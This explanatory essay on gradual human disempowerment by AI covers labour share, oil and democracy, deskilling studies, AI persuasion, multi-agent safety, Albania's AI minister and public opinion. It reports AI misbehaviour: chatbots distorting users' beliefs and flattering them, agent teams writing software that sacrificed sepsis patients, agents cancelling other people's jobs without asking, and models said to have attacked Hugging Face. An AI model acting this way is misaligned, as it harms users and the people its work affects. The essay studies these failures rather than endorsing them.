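Many economists are less worried than this because of comparative advantage, which lets even the weaker party gain from trade. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode about Restrepo's paper, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common analogy in which people are to AI as ants are to people. Even if the analogy holds, people might be worth trading with, because an AI that does one job gives up the chance to do another.

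This shows that people would have something to sell, but not what price they would get for it. Suppose AI systems can design a thousand houses in the time an architect designs one, but can build only ten in the time a human crew builds one. Their advantage is greater in design, so while chips are scarce, it seems best for them to design the houses and for people to build them. As the supply of chips grows, unused designs pile up while the crews finish as many houses as before. The chips' owners then earn more by using some of the chips to run building robots. After that, nobody will pay a crew more than the robots cost for the same work.

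Restrepo calls this kind of work "bottleneck work", meaning that the economy cannot keep growing unless people or machines do more of it. He expects machines to do all of it eventually. People might keep some supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and live music, because an economy can grow without more of it, but only while they were cheaper than machines.

The main objection concerns physical work. Mathematics has proved much easier for computers than walking across a cluttered room, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* changes Restrepo's assumptions to reflect this, and finds that people could go on doing some essential physical tasks for a very long time if automating them takes enough computing. Labour's share of income would then stay above zero even as the economy grew. Plumbers, for example, might do well, at least until robots improved.

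Restrepo writes that "in the AGI world, we would not be missed," where AGI means artificial general intelligence. His examples of bottleneck work include policing, national security and decision-making, jobs in which people can stop a government by refusing to cooperate. If he is right, the jobs that people kept would give them little power over anyone. Musicians, for example, are much less able than soldiers to bring down a president by going on strike.

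### Labour's share so far

Workers' share of American income has fallen to a record low, below half for the first time since 1929, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), published on 3 December. In 1980, pay and benefits made up 58% of gross domestic income, the total income earned from production in the country. By the third quarter of 2025 the figure was 51.4%, according to a February article in Fortune (2026). The share fell by 6.6 percentage points over those forty-five years, then by more than 1.4 in about a year.

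The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different measure, which gives higher figures but also shows a decline. The newsletter Popular Information reports that this measure fell from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

The faster fall over the past year is consistent with AI starting to replace workers, but one year is a short time and there are other explanations. GDN Online lists weaker unions and globalization among the causes of the decades of decline. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Fortune (2026) in September that the productivity gains behind the gap between wages and profits largely came before the AI boom. ITIF, a technology think tank, notes that rental income rose 92% between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries rose 68%. Rental income in the national accounts includes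 the rent homeowners would get if they let out their own homes. Part of the decline may therefore reflect a shortage of housing, and some of the rent counted belongs to workers who own their homes.

Economists interviewed by S&P Global (2026) in June disagreed, and described AI as a leading contributor since the pandemic. One said that companies were spending heavily on data centres, with the returns going largely to shareholders. Another said that AI had let many firms delay or reduce hiring. Both could be true. Profits from a data-centre boom can lower labour's share without making any worker dispensable, but firms that stop hiring because AI does the work are doing what Drago and Laine predict. National totals cannot separate the two effects, so researchers would need to compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

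High wages in a partly automated economy could also give false reassurance about a fully automated one. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find that wages can stay high as long as labour is scarce relative to capital, then drop steeply once machines can do nearly everything.

### What oil did to democracy

No government has yet relied on AI profits for its revenue, but several have relied on oil, which brings in a lot of money and employs few people. If rulers listen to their people because they need people's work and taxes, those with oil revenue should listen less.

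In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross tested whether oil exports make states less democratic, using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each state from 0 for complete autocracy to 10 for full democracy, and controlled for income, religion, how democratic the state had been earlier, and membership of the OECD group of rich industrial countries. He found that a state as dependent on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Exports of food and other crops, which take far more workers to produce, did not.

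The damage was greatest in poor countries. According to Ross's model, a new oil field that earned $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of twenty million people by 0.93 points if average income was $800, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000. He saw no clear harm in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Ross also looked for reasons. Governments that relied more on taxing incomes, profits and sales tended to become more democratic, as one would expect if taxpayers demand a say. This effect faded within two or three years. Oil states spent more on their armed forces. States where more men worked in industry and services moved further towards democracy, perhaps because people with specialized skills have more bargaining power. Ross called this evidence suggestive because much of the data was missing.

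A serious objection to Ross's method is that comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark, for example, may attribute the effects of a much older history to oil, since Saudi Arabia was already an absolute monarchy when prospectors found oil there in 1938. A better test is to compare each country with its own past. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he mentioned in a footnote. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil or minerals held democracy back. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) used several measures of democracy and also found no robust long-run effect.

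Ross returned to the question with Jørgen Juel Andersen in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's data. Andersen and Ross agree that oil had no strong effect on democracy before the 1970s, but find a large one since about 1980, even when they compare countries with their own past. They attribute the change to governments across the developing world taking over oil fields in the 1970s from foreign companies that had kept most of the profit. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Many oil states became somewhat freer, as Haber and Menaldo had observed, but other countries did so much faster.

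This reply is persuasive because it explains why the two sides disagreed, and because the effect appears when the theory predicts, once the money reached the rulers. Ross's later review, *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (2015), cites a statistical synthesis of 29 studies that found a robust negative effect of oil on democracy. It also reports that oil clearly helps autocracies survive. Studies of existing democracies disagree, however, and some find that oil makes them more stable. The evidence is therefore weakest for existing democracies like the United States, which has the largest AI industry.

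Oil is also an imperfect stand-in for AI. Oil money pays for soldiers and officials but cannot replace them, so an oil-rich king still has to keep his army loyal. AI could be worse in that respect because it might replace them. But AI profits go first to companies, and governments have to tax them. That resembles the oil industry before the 1970s, when Andersen and Ross find no oil curse. However, AI companies may have more influence over their own governments than foreign oil companies had over theirs.

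The Gulf states also show that being needed does not guarantee political influence. Foreigners do most of the work in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates but have almost no political power. Employers can send home a worker who complains and hire another. Work gives people influence only when they can collectively refuse to do it and are hard to replace.

### Why elites gave people the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that most poor men in Europe won the vote because the rich were afraid of them. The rich had a reason to refuse, since voters without property were likely to tax them. Money alone might have calmed a crowd, but the rich could have stopped paying once the crowd went home. The vote allowed the poor to keep taking a share of the money after that.

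Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rich can afford to pay each poor family £10 a year, and that a revolution would be worth £6 a year to the family after the destruction. If unrest breaks out in one year out of ten and the rich pay only in those years, their promise is worth about £1 a year, so the family prefers revolution. The vote is worth the full £10 a year, which is enough to prevent a revolution. If unrest breaks out in nine years out of ten, the promise is worth about £9 a year, and the rich can prevent a revolution without giving up power. A constant threat of revolution can therefore delay democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this explains why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, got a welfare state long before it got real parliamentary government.

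The British record fits their account fairly well. Earl Grey said in 1831 that he was proposing reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Riots in Hyde Park came shortly before the Reform Act of 1867, which raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. In Sweden, conservatives gave way in 1918 amid an economic crisis, workers' protests, and revolutions in Russia and Germany.

Some historians put more weight on rivalry between parties. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage*, argue that much of the British elite stood to gain from reform, because a larger electorate forced politicians to offer public services such as clean water instead of favours to a few. On their account, people could gain influence without frightening the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves accept that British women won the vote mainly because attitudes had changed.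 The suffragettes used vandalism and arson, but they did not threaten a revolution.

If governments extended political rights mainly because they feared revolt, people without jobs could still have influence, since an unemployed crowd can storm a palace. They would lose that influence once machines could stop the crowd. Human work mattered in past revolts mostly because people could refuse to do it, as in the strikes in Sweden and the mutinies in the German forces in 1918. So automating armies and police forces may matter more to democracy than automating offices.

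Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model that people who have the vote cannot lose it, so the model cannot show whether they would keep it. They defend this assumption by saying that excluding people becomes difficult once parties have formed. Excluding people would be less difficult for a government that did not need them.

Rights sometimes outlast the need that produced them. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting young men to fight in Vietnam. Campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The draft ended in 1973, but 18-year-olds can still vote. The army still needed volunteers after the draft, but not most of the people who had gained the right.

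### People who already live without working

Pensioners are the most obvious counterexample to the claim that influence depends on work. They produce little that a government can tax, and few of them could fight. Yet since 2011 British governments have promised to raise the state pension each year by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5%, whichever is highest. This is a better guarantee than most workers have, and governments have broken it only once, when they left out earnings for a year after the pandemic.

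Pensioners vote in large numbers, and younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If almost nobody worked, people living on public money could no longer rely on the sympathy of workers, but they would be the great majority and could outvote everyone else. On this reasoning, universal unemployment might be politically safer than the unemployment of one group.

Pensioners still rely on other people's work to make their votes count. Clerks count the ballots, tax officers collect the money, judges rule against ministers, and soldiers would probably refuse to keep a defeated prime minister in office. Most of these people have reasons of their own to respect the result. If machines did all these jobs and obeyed whoever was in office, a majority of pensioners could win every election and still depend on the loser's willingness to leave. The example of pensioners shows that individuals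 can have influence without working, but not that a society could do without people in the jobs that enforce its decisions.

Owners of capital also have influence without working. An heir who has never had a job can fund a campaign, buy a newspaper or move a fortune abroad. If everyone owned a share of the computer chips, perhaps everyone could have some of this influence. Restrepo suggests treating computing as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns.

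Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue since 1982. The payment is popular, and residents have kept their democracy. But in 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. Walker was unpopular by the next election and dropped out of the race. The case suggests that the security of a public dividend depends on the votes that defend it. Private shares might be safer because rich people would want courts to protect shares like their own, though poor families might sell theirs. Private property also has to be enforced, so people living on private shares and people living on a public dividend might both depend on whoever commanded the police.

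The claim that influence depends on work therefore has considerable truth in it but is too simple. People who do not work can keep their votes, benefits and property as long as enough others, with some independence from the ruler, hold the jobs that uphold those rights. So Drago and Laine overstate the danger of mass unemployment and understate the danger of replacing soldiers, judges and officials.

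### Evidence that would decide it

The best test would resemble the later oil studies. Some governments will rely on taxes from AI companies sooner than others. Researchers could follow the early ones for ten or twenty years, compare them with similar countries that still rely on taxes from wages, and record what happens when voters and the companies want different things. If governments that no longer needed wage-earners kept taxing the companies and paying for schools, the intelligence curse would look much less likely.

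Comparisons within a country could give an earlier answer. If AI eliminates most of the jobs in one town but not in the next, researchers could check whether legislators respond less to voters who lost their jobs. They would have to compare people with similar incomes who vote equally often, because poor people already vote less, and politicians may ignore them for that reason.

To distinguish the effects of losing jobs from the effects of losing the power to refuse, researchers would also need cases where only one of these losses occurs. One country might automate most office work but keep people in its police and army, while another automated its police and army but kept its office workers. If protests kept winning concessions in the first country but stopped winning them in the second, keeping people in a few hundred thousand enforcement jobs might protect popular influence better than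 trying to save every job.

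## What relying on AI does to judgement and decisions

People can keep their jobs and their votes and still let AI decide for them. An official who can refuse an order, for example, is a weak safeguard if she asks an AI system whether to refuse it. Researchers have begun to measure how relying on AI affects judgement, mostly by studying ordinary chatbots over short periods.

### Conversations that could mislead

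The largest study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), looked for harm in 1.5 million real conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Under one definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their own values. This is closer to a loss of personal autonomy than to a loss of collective control. Claude might distort a man's beliefs by agreeing that the police and his colleagues are stalking him. It might distort a woman's value judgements by declaring that her boyfriend is a bad person, or her actions by writing the messages she sends him, word for word. Losing a skill does not count in itself, so someone who can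 no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is no more disempowered than before.

A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the rest for each kind of distortion on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set that people had also graded, over 95% of its grades fell within one level of the human grade, though that is a fairly loose standard with only four levels.

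Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. Counting moderate cases as well, the three kinds together appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development. A chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

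Most of these figures describe what might happen to a user, and signs that it had happened were rarer. Users seemed to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and had acted in a way that did not reflect their values in 0.018%. Some of the latter had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once. The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something later seldom return to tell the chatbot.

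Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Part of the rise came from people discussing personal matters more often, but the rate also went up within those topics. The people who leave ratings may have changed too. If models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer users will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more of the rated sample.

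Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to the average conversation. Those who had adopted a false belief were also more satisfied than average, presumably because they did not know it was false. Users who had acted against their values were much less satisfied. This matters because AI companies use ratings in training. In tests, the kind of scoring model that companies train on people's preferences did little to discourage such answers, though it did not strongly favour them either.

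*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering AI became less willing to resolve it, but trusted that AI more and were keener to use it again. A month-long randomised trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), found that an AI that sought a relationship with its users lifted their mood about 2.5 percentage points more than one that avoided doing so. This effect faded with repeated use, and the users' wellbeing did not improve.

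### Delegation and dependence

A manager who lets a chatbot write her emails has delegated a task if she could manage writing them herself from tomorrow. She depends on the chatbot if she could not, either because she has lost the skill or because her employer now expects four times as many emails as a person can write. Taking the AI away is a direct test of whether she depends on it, which ratings and surveys cannot easily show.

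*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the better controlled of two trials on fractions, people worked through eleven problems with or without GPT-5, then did three more without help. Those who had used AI solved 71% of the last three, and the others solved 77%. The earlier trial found a much larger gap, 57% against 74%, but its rules for excluding people probably left more weak participants in the AI group. AI users also gave up on more problems, though in the better controlled trial that difference could have been chance.

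Fifteen minutes is too short to forget fractions, so the participants had probably missed some practice or lost interest in making an effort. They earned nothing extra for correct answers, and they lost access to the AI without warning. Performance suffered mainly among the 61% of AI users who said they mostly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have cared less to begin with.

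*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 1,174 Argentine adults diagnosed a business problem and replied to an email from their boss, some with an AI assistant and some without. Everyone then answered questions about the problem without AI. Those who had used the assistant did no worse than those who hadn't, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. The less educated had gained 1.24 standard deviations while they had the assistant, so most of the benefit disappeared when it was removed. The questions were about the problem participants had just worked on, so some may have remembered what the assistant told them.

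Results from schools and universities are also mixed. In a study of about 1,000 high-school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of them unrestricted access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), these students did 48% better than the others in practice but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version designed to tutor students largely avoided this harm. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students who got earlier access to AI while learning to write proofs earned higher homework marks but did about as well as their classmates in the next exam. Whether the AI does the practice for the student seems to matter a good deal.

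A larger test came in 2023, when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's data protection authority. Kreitmeir and Raschky followed 36,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *AI and jobs* (2025) reports that less experienced programmers worked faster and wrote better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became slightly slower at routine tasks. These programmers could still do the work they had delegated. But ChatGPT was only four months old, and a ban today would be a much harder test of that ability.

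People may also believe they depend on AI when they do not. *Resume-ing Control* (2026), an interview study of recruiters, quotes one who said, "I cannot do my job without ChatGPT." She will not find out whether this is true unless she tries working without it, and if she goes a few years without trying, she probably will become dependent on it.

### Doctors who stop using AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill at work comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, studied 19 experienced doctors and counted only the colonoscopies they did without AI. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% of 648 in the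 three months after, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

If lost skill explains the fall, these doctors were missing about a fifth of the patients they would once have identified. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists critics' objections to that explanation: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and the number of adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall significantly.

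A Norwegian trial followed 13 doctors through a period without AI, a period with it and another without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often they found a polyp at least five millimetres across in 5,013 colonoscopies. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The rate for the seven less experienced doctors rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no lasting gain or loss in either group.

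The trial is reassuring but does not refute the Polish result. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The AI had not helped those doctors find more polyps, so they had little reason to rely on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in the final period. The trial also had no comparison group that never used AI.

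### Chatbots that change people's minds

Someone else's AI can also change the opinions of people who have kept all their skills. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told only to be persuasive moved people's opinions by an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. The average was 10.6 points for models told to use facts and evidence. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36–42% of the original change.

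Information about the individual user added less than one point to the effect, which counts against the common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting their personal data. Extra training added more, raising the effect of a small model that anyone can download from about six points to nine, roughly the same as a version of the much larger GPT-4o. A few companies may therefore find it hard to monopolize political persuasion. Persuading people with true facts does not reduce their autonomy, but the methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

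AI is now more persuasive than the best human persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses. AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did, and a further eight hours of coaching did not close the gap. The advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to a debater's reply length and speed. This suggests that AI persuades better because it supplies far more information in the same time, not because it has special insight into people. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

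The people in these experiments had agreed to talk to a persuader, and they heard only one side. In an election, opponents would have the same tools, and most voters would ignore the message. Even so, Bostrom and MIRI expect persuasion to be one of the abilities that give a superintelligence power over people. A lead of a few points over a champion debater would be enough to swing a close election, but it is far short of the ability to persuade anyone of anything.

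### Decisions by groups of agents

As people delegate more, their AI agents increasingly have to work with other agents. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as one agent running on the same model. The task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. Meeting both requirements was impossible, because catching that many cases would cost at least $1,445 a patient on average.

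Teams of AI agents, each with one manager and eight programmers, tended to write software that sacrificed patients to save money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, a team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than a single agent's, a difference of 16 or 17 of the 28 patients in the test. With two weaker models the gap was five points or less. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A company therefore could not predict how a team would behave from the model's ability or from how it behaved when working alone.

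The main reason in the sepsis task seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three steps accounted for 84% of the gap, though they explained the news results less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what the whole system had to achieve. The experiment used only Claude models. It also reveals a trade-off, because developers trying to stop agents from exceeding their instructions want them to stick to their assigned tasks.

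Often, each agent will work for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares groups of such agents with a single coordinator that serves everyone, using 77 scenarios in which people must share something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result for researchers sharing a computing budget, while separate agents achieved 30%, even though they could message one another. Larger groups did worse, partly because many agents never acted. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or cut back other people's jobs without asking.

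If the AI delegates that Kulveit and colleagues propose bargain this badly, people will have a good reason to let one AI decide for everyone, and whoever runs it will gain power over them. Better rules might remove much of the pressure to hand decisions to one AI. In the clinic, where patients' agents competed for urgent appointments, clearer instructions raised the success of the separate Opus 5 agents from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

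AI agents that run on the same few models may also make the same mistake at once. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), AI agents chose between two roads. When they shared a forecast of what the others would do, their average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, though any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. When 15 agents shared the roads with five people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, so anyone who had delegated the choice to an agent would have done better to make it themselves.

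### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone further than any other government in giving AI a formal title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025) reported that Diella was to manage and award all public contracts, which Rama said would make the process "100% free of corruption". Days later, Diella's avatar, an animated woman in traditional dress, told parliament that the system was "not here to replace people, but to help them" (Fortune, 2025).

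Diella's powers seem to be much smaller than its title implies. It began as an assistant on e-Albania, the website where Albanians apply for official documents. The German broadcaster DW described official decisions by Diella as a future possibility. The Albanian government says it has invested heavily in training and that ministries have handed their procurement to a public body called the Central Purchasing Operator. These accounts do not suggest that an AI now awards Albania's public contracts.

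Less conspicuous uses of AI may have more influence. Brojka (2026) notes in *AI in public Procurement* that Albania also uses AI to translate its laws and align them with European Union law. The government plans 83 AI assistants, one for each of the ruling party's members of parliament, and expects them to be working by the end of 2026. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, they will record debates, brief members on what they missed and suggest how to respond. Members will still cast their own votes, but they might start to think alike if all 83 take suggestions from the same system.

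So far this is limited delegation. Rama could abolish Diella's post tomorrow and the state would still award contracts. It would become dependence if Diella judged every tender for ten years and the state no longer employed anyone who could tell a good bid from a bad one. A new government elected on a promise to remove Diella might then find that it could not. Artan Fuga, an Albanian professor of communications, sees a more immediate danger. He told DW that Diella distracts the opposition from the government's record and encourages the idea that a pure intelligence makes parliamentary control unnecessary.

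### What a longer study could measure

The conditions in these studies are far from a singularity. Participants could close the chat, check a fraction or overrule the software, and none of the researchers measured a loss of collective control. The findings are most relevant to the early stages of gradual disempowerment and to Krook's theory of lost skills. Even there, the evidence about organizations is thin. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of this research, notes that claims about organizations rest on studies of individuals, and calls for long studies in real workplaces.

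A good study of whether people are delegating to AI or becoming dependent on it would randomly assign whole hospitals or offices to different ways of using AI and follow them for at least three years. Every six months, each workplace would go without AI for two weeks. At some workplaces, staff would also practise without it one day a week. Researchers would record how much worse decisions became and how long people took to recover. Staff who recovered within days every time would still be delegating, while those who took longer each time would be becoming dependent. Comparing workplaces with and without weekly practice would show whether dependence is easy to prevent.

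The study would need about 1,900 colonoscopies in each group to have an 80% chance of picking up a fall in doctors' detection rates from 28% to 24%, and considerably more to allow for differences between doctors and hospitals. During the weeks when doctors work without AI, the system could still run, hidden from them, and alert a second doctor to anything they missed, so that the experiment would not harm patients.

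Researchers could learn more about a singularity by studying tasks at which AI already outperforms all the staff. They could plant harmless errors in the AI's advice and count how many the staff caught each year. An office's decisions might improve every year while its staff caught fewer of the errors, and without the count its managers would see only the improvement.

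## Whether societies would notice and push back

An office's managers may not notice when staff stop catching an AI system's errors. Millions of lost jobs across a country would be much harder to overlook, and people could vote, strike or riot in response. Accounts of gradual disempowerment describe little such resistance, and Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that this makes the accounts implausible. He mainly criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' account of a step-by-step loss of control and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating smaller harms.

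### A society without opponents

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects first that the gradual scenarios, where each loss of influence leads to another, include only positive feedback, which reinforces a change. In his view, they leave out negative feedback, which counteracts a change, as a thermostat does when it turns off the heating in a warm room. He attributes this omission to technological determinism, which Narayanan and Kapoor also reject. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, since people still decide whether to walk through it.

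People's decisions depend on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, if a company dismisses 5,000 people because of its managers' mistakes but the public thinks AI was the cause, people will be angry at AI. Jedlička thinks forecasters who extend today's trends treat people's attitudes as fixed, though attitudes can change faster than technology does.

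Beliefs matter most once people organize around them. The Luddites, English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to spoil companies' training data. Jedlička imagines two hostile blocs forming, "AI-loyalists" who depend on the AI industry for their living and "anti-AI radicals" who have lost jobs or autonomy to it. Many of the radicals would be skilled professionals, who may organize better than earlier machine-breakers did.

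AI in private life could also divide people. In one experiment that Jedlička cites, children grew attached within days to robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. Adults who grew up with such companions might defend AI. But psychologists describe reactance, the urge to recover a freedom that seems under threat, and a teenager whose AI minder reads her messages and sets her bedtime may come to hate it for this reason.

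Countries would also react differently. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections to soften the shock of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party to control AI more tightly than American governments do. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would spread in much the same way everywhere.

His most original idea is the "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of a technological singularity. The reaction would have to be strong enough to redirect how people develop, use or govern AI, so ordinary protest or a delayed law would not count. Suppose that most voters in a large country came to believe that machines would take control within five years. They might elect a government that closed the data centres, and so prevent the takeover they expected. A government with the same belief might instead take over the AI companies and speed up their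 work to make sure it got there first.

Jedlička does not say which of these is more likely. He accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order, and that the gradual scenarios could unfold roughly as described for a long time before unrest erupted. He also admits that he has no systematic way to turn his mechanisms into forecasts. His theory is hard to test because both a quiet decade and a revolution would fit it. It is more useful as a reason to distrust confident predictions of a smooth decline than as a prediction.

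Jedlička is also a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider taxes, regulation and revolt, and argue that each would get weaker as AI replaced people. He himself notes that they expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent a revolution. Jedlička and Kulveit's group disagree mainly about whether resistance would come early enough to work.

### Whether resistance would work

The best defense of the gradual view is that those who resist lose ground to competitors, so a country that refuses to automate may fall behind until its example no longer matters. The Luddites' experience fits this fairly well. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers to suppress the unrest, and the mills kept mechanizing.

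The Swing rioters had more success against threshing machines. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé wrote in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines did not return on the old scale, and judged these farm labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the nineteenth century. But many farmers had gained little from the machines, because labour was cheap. Resistance is easier when a technology saves its owners little money, so AI may be harder to resist, because AI companies expect it to save a great deal.

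The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike is harder for the gradual view to explain. After 148 days, the writers won limits on how studios may use AI. The contract covered all the major studios, so obeying it put none of them at a disadvantage to the others. The writers succeeded because the studios still needed their scripts, so this kind of resistance has to come before AI replaces people.

A second answer is that AI could change what people want. Chatbots can already out-argue champion debaters, so a company or government could use them to calm its critics. But so far, Americans have used AI more and liked it less. The share who had tried a major AI tool rose from 50% in November 2024 to 72% in a later survey, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) reports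 from Pew Research Center surveys that Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in June 2026. If ordinary chatbots are winning people over to AI, other influences are outweighing them, though a deliberate campaign might win over more people.

### What people told pollsters in 2026

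In a poll of 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) puts the share who said "too fast" at 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

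Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found that 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Most Americans therefore seem closer to the writers who fear human tyrants than to those who fear a machine takeover.

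Such results can depend on wording, so Roser compared five surveys of randomly chosen people. When a question offered a neutral answer, many people chose it, including 37% in Pew's survey. But in all five surveys, negative views outnumbered positive ones.

Opinion elsewhere is more favourable. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) reports that excitement and nervousness were almost equal across 32 countries, and that the same people often felt both. People in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited, and those in Europe and North America more nervous. These regional differences support Jedlička's view that countries will take different paths. They also support the gradual view, because AI could advance fastest in the countries least worried about it.

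People who worry about AI do not necessarily act on that worry. Of 3,008 American voters polled in late May and early June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face the next month, so AI may matter more to voters now. Voters may also see no way to vote on the issue. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

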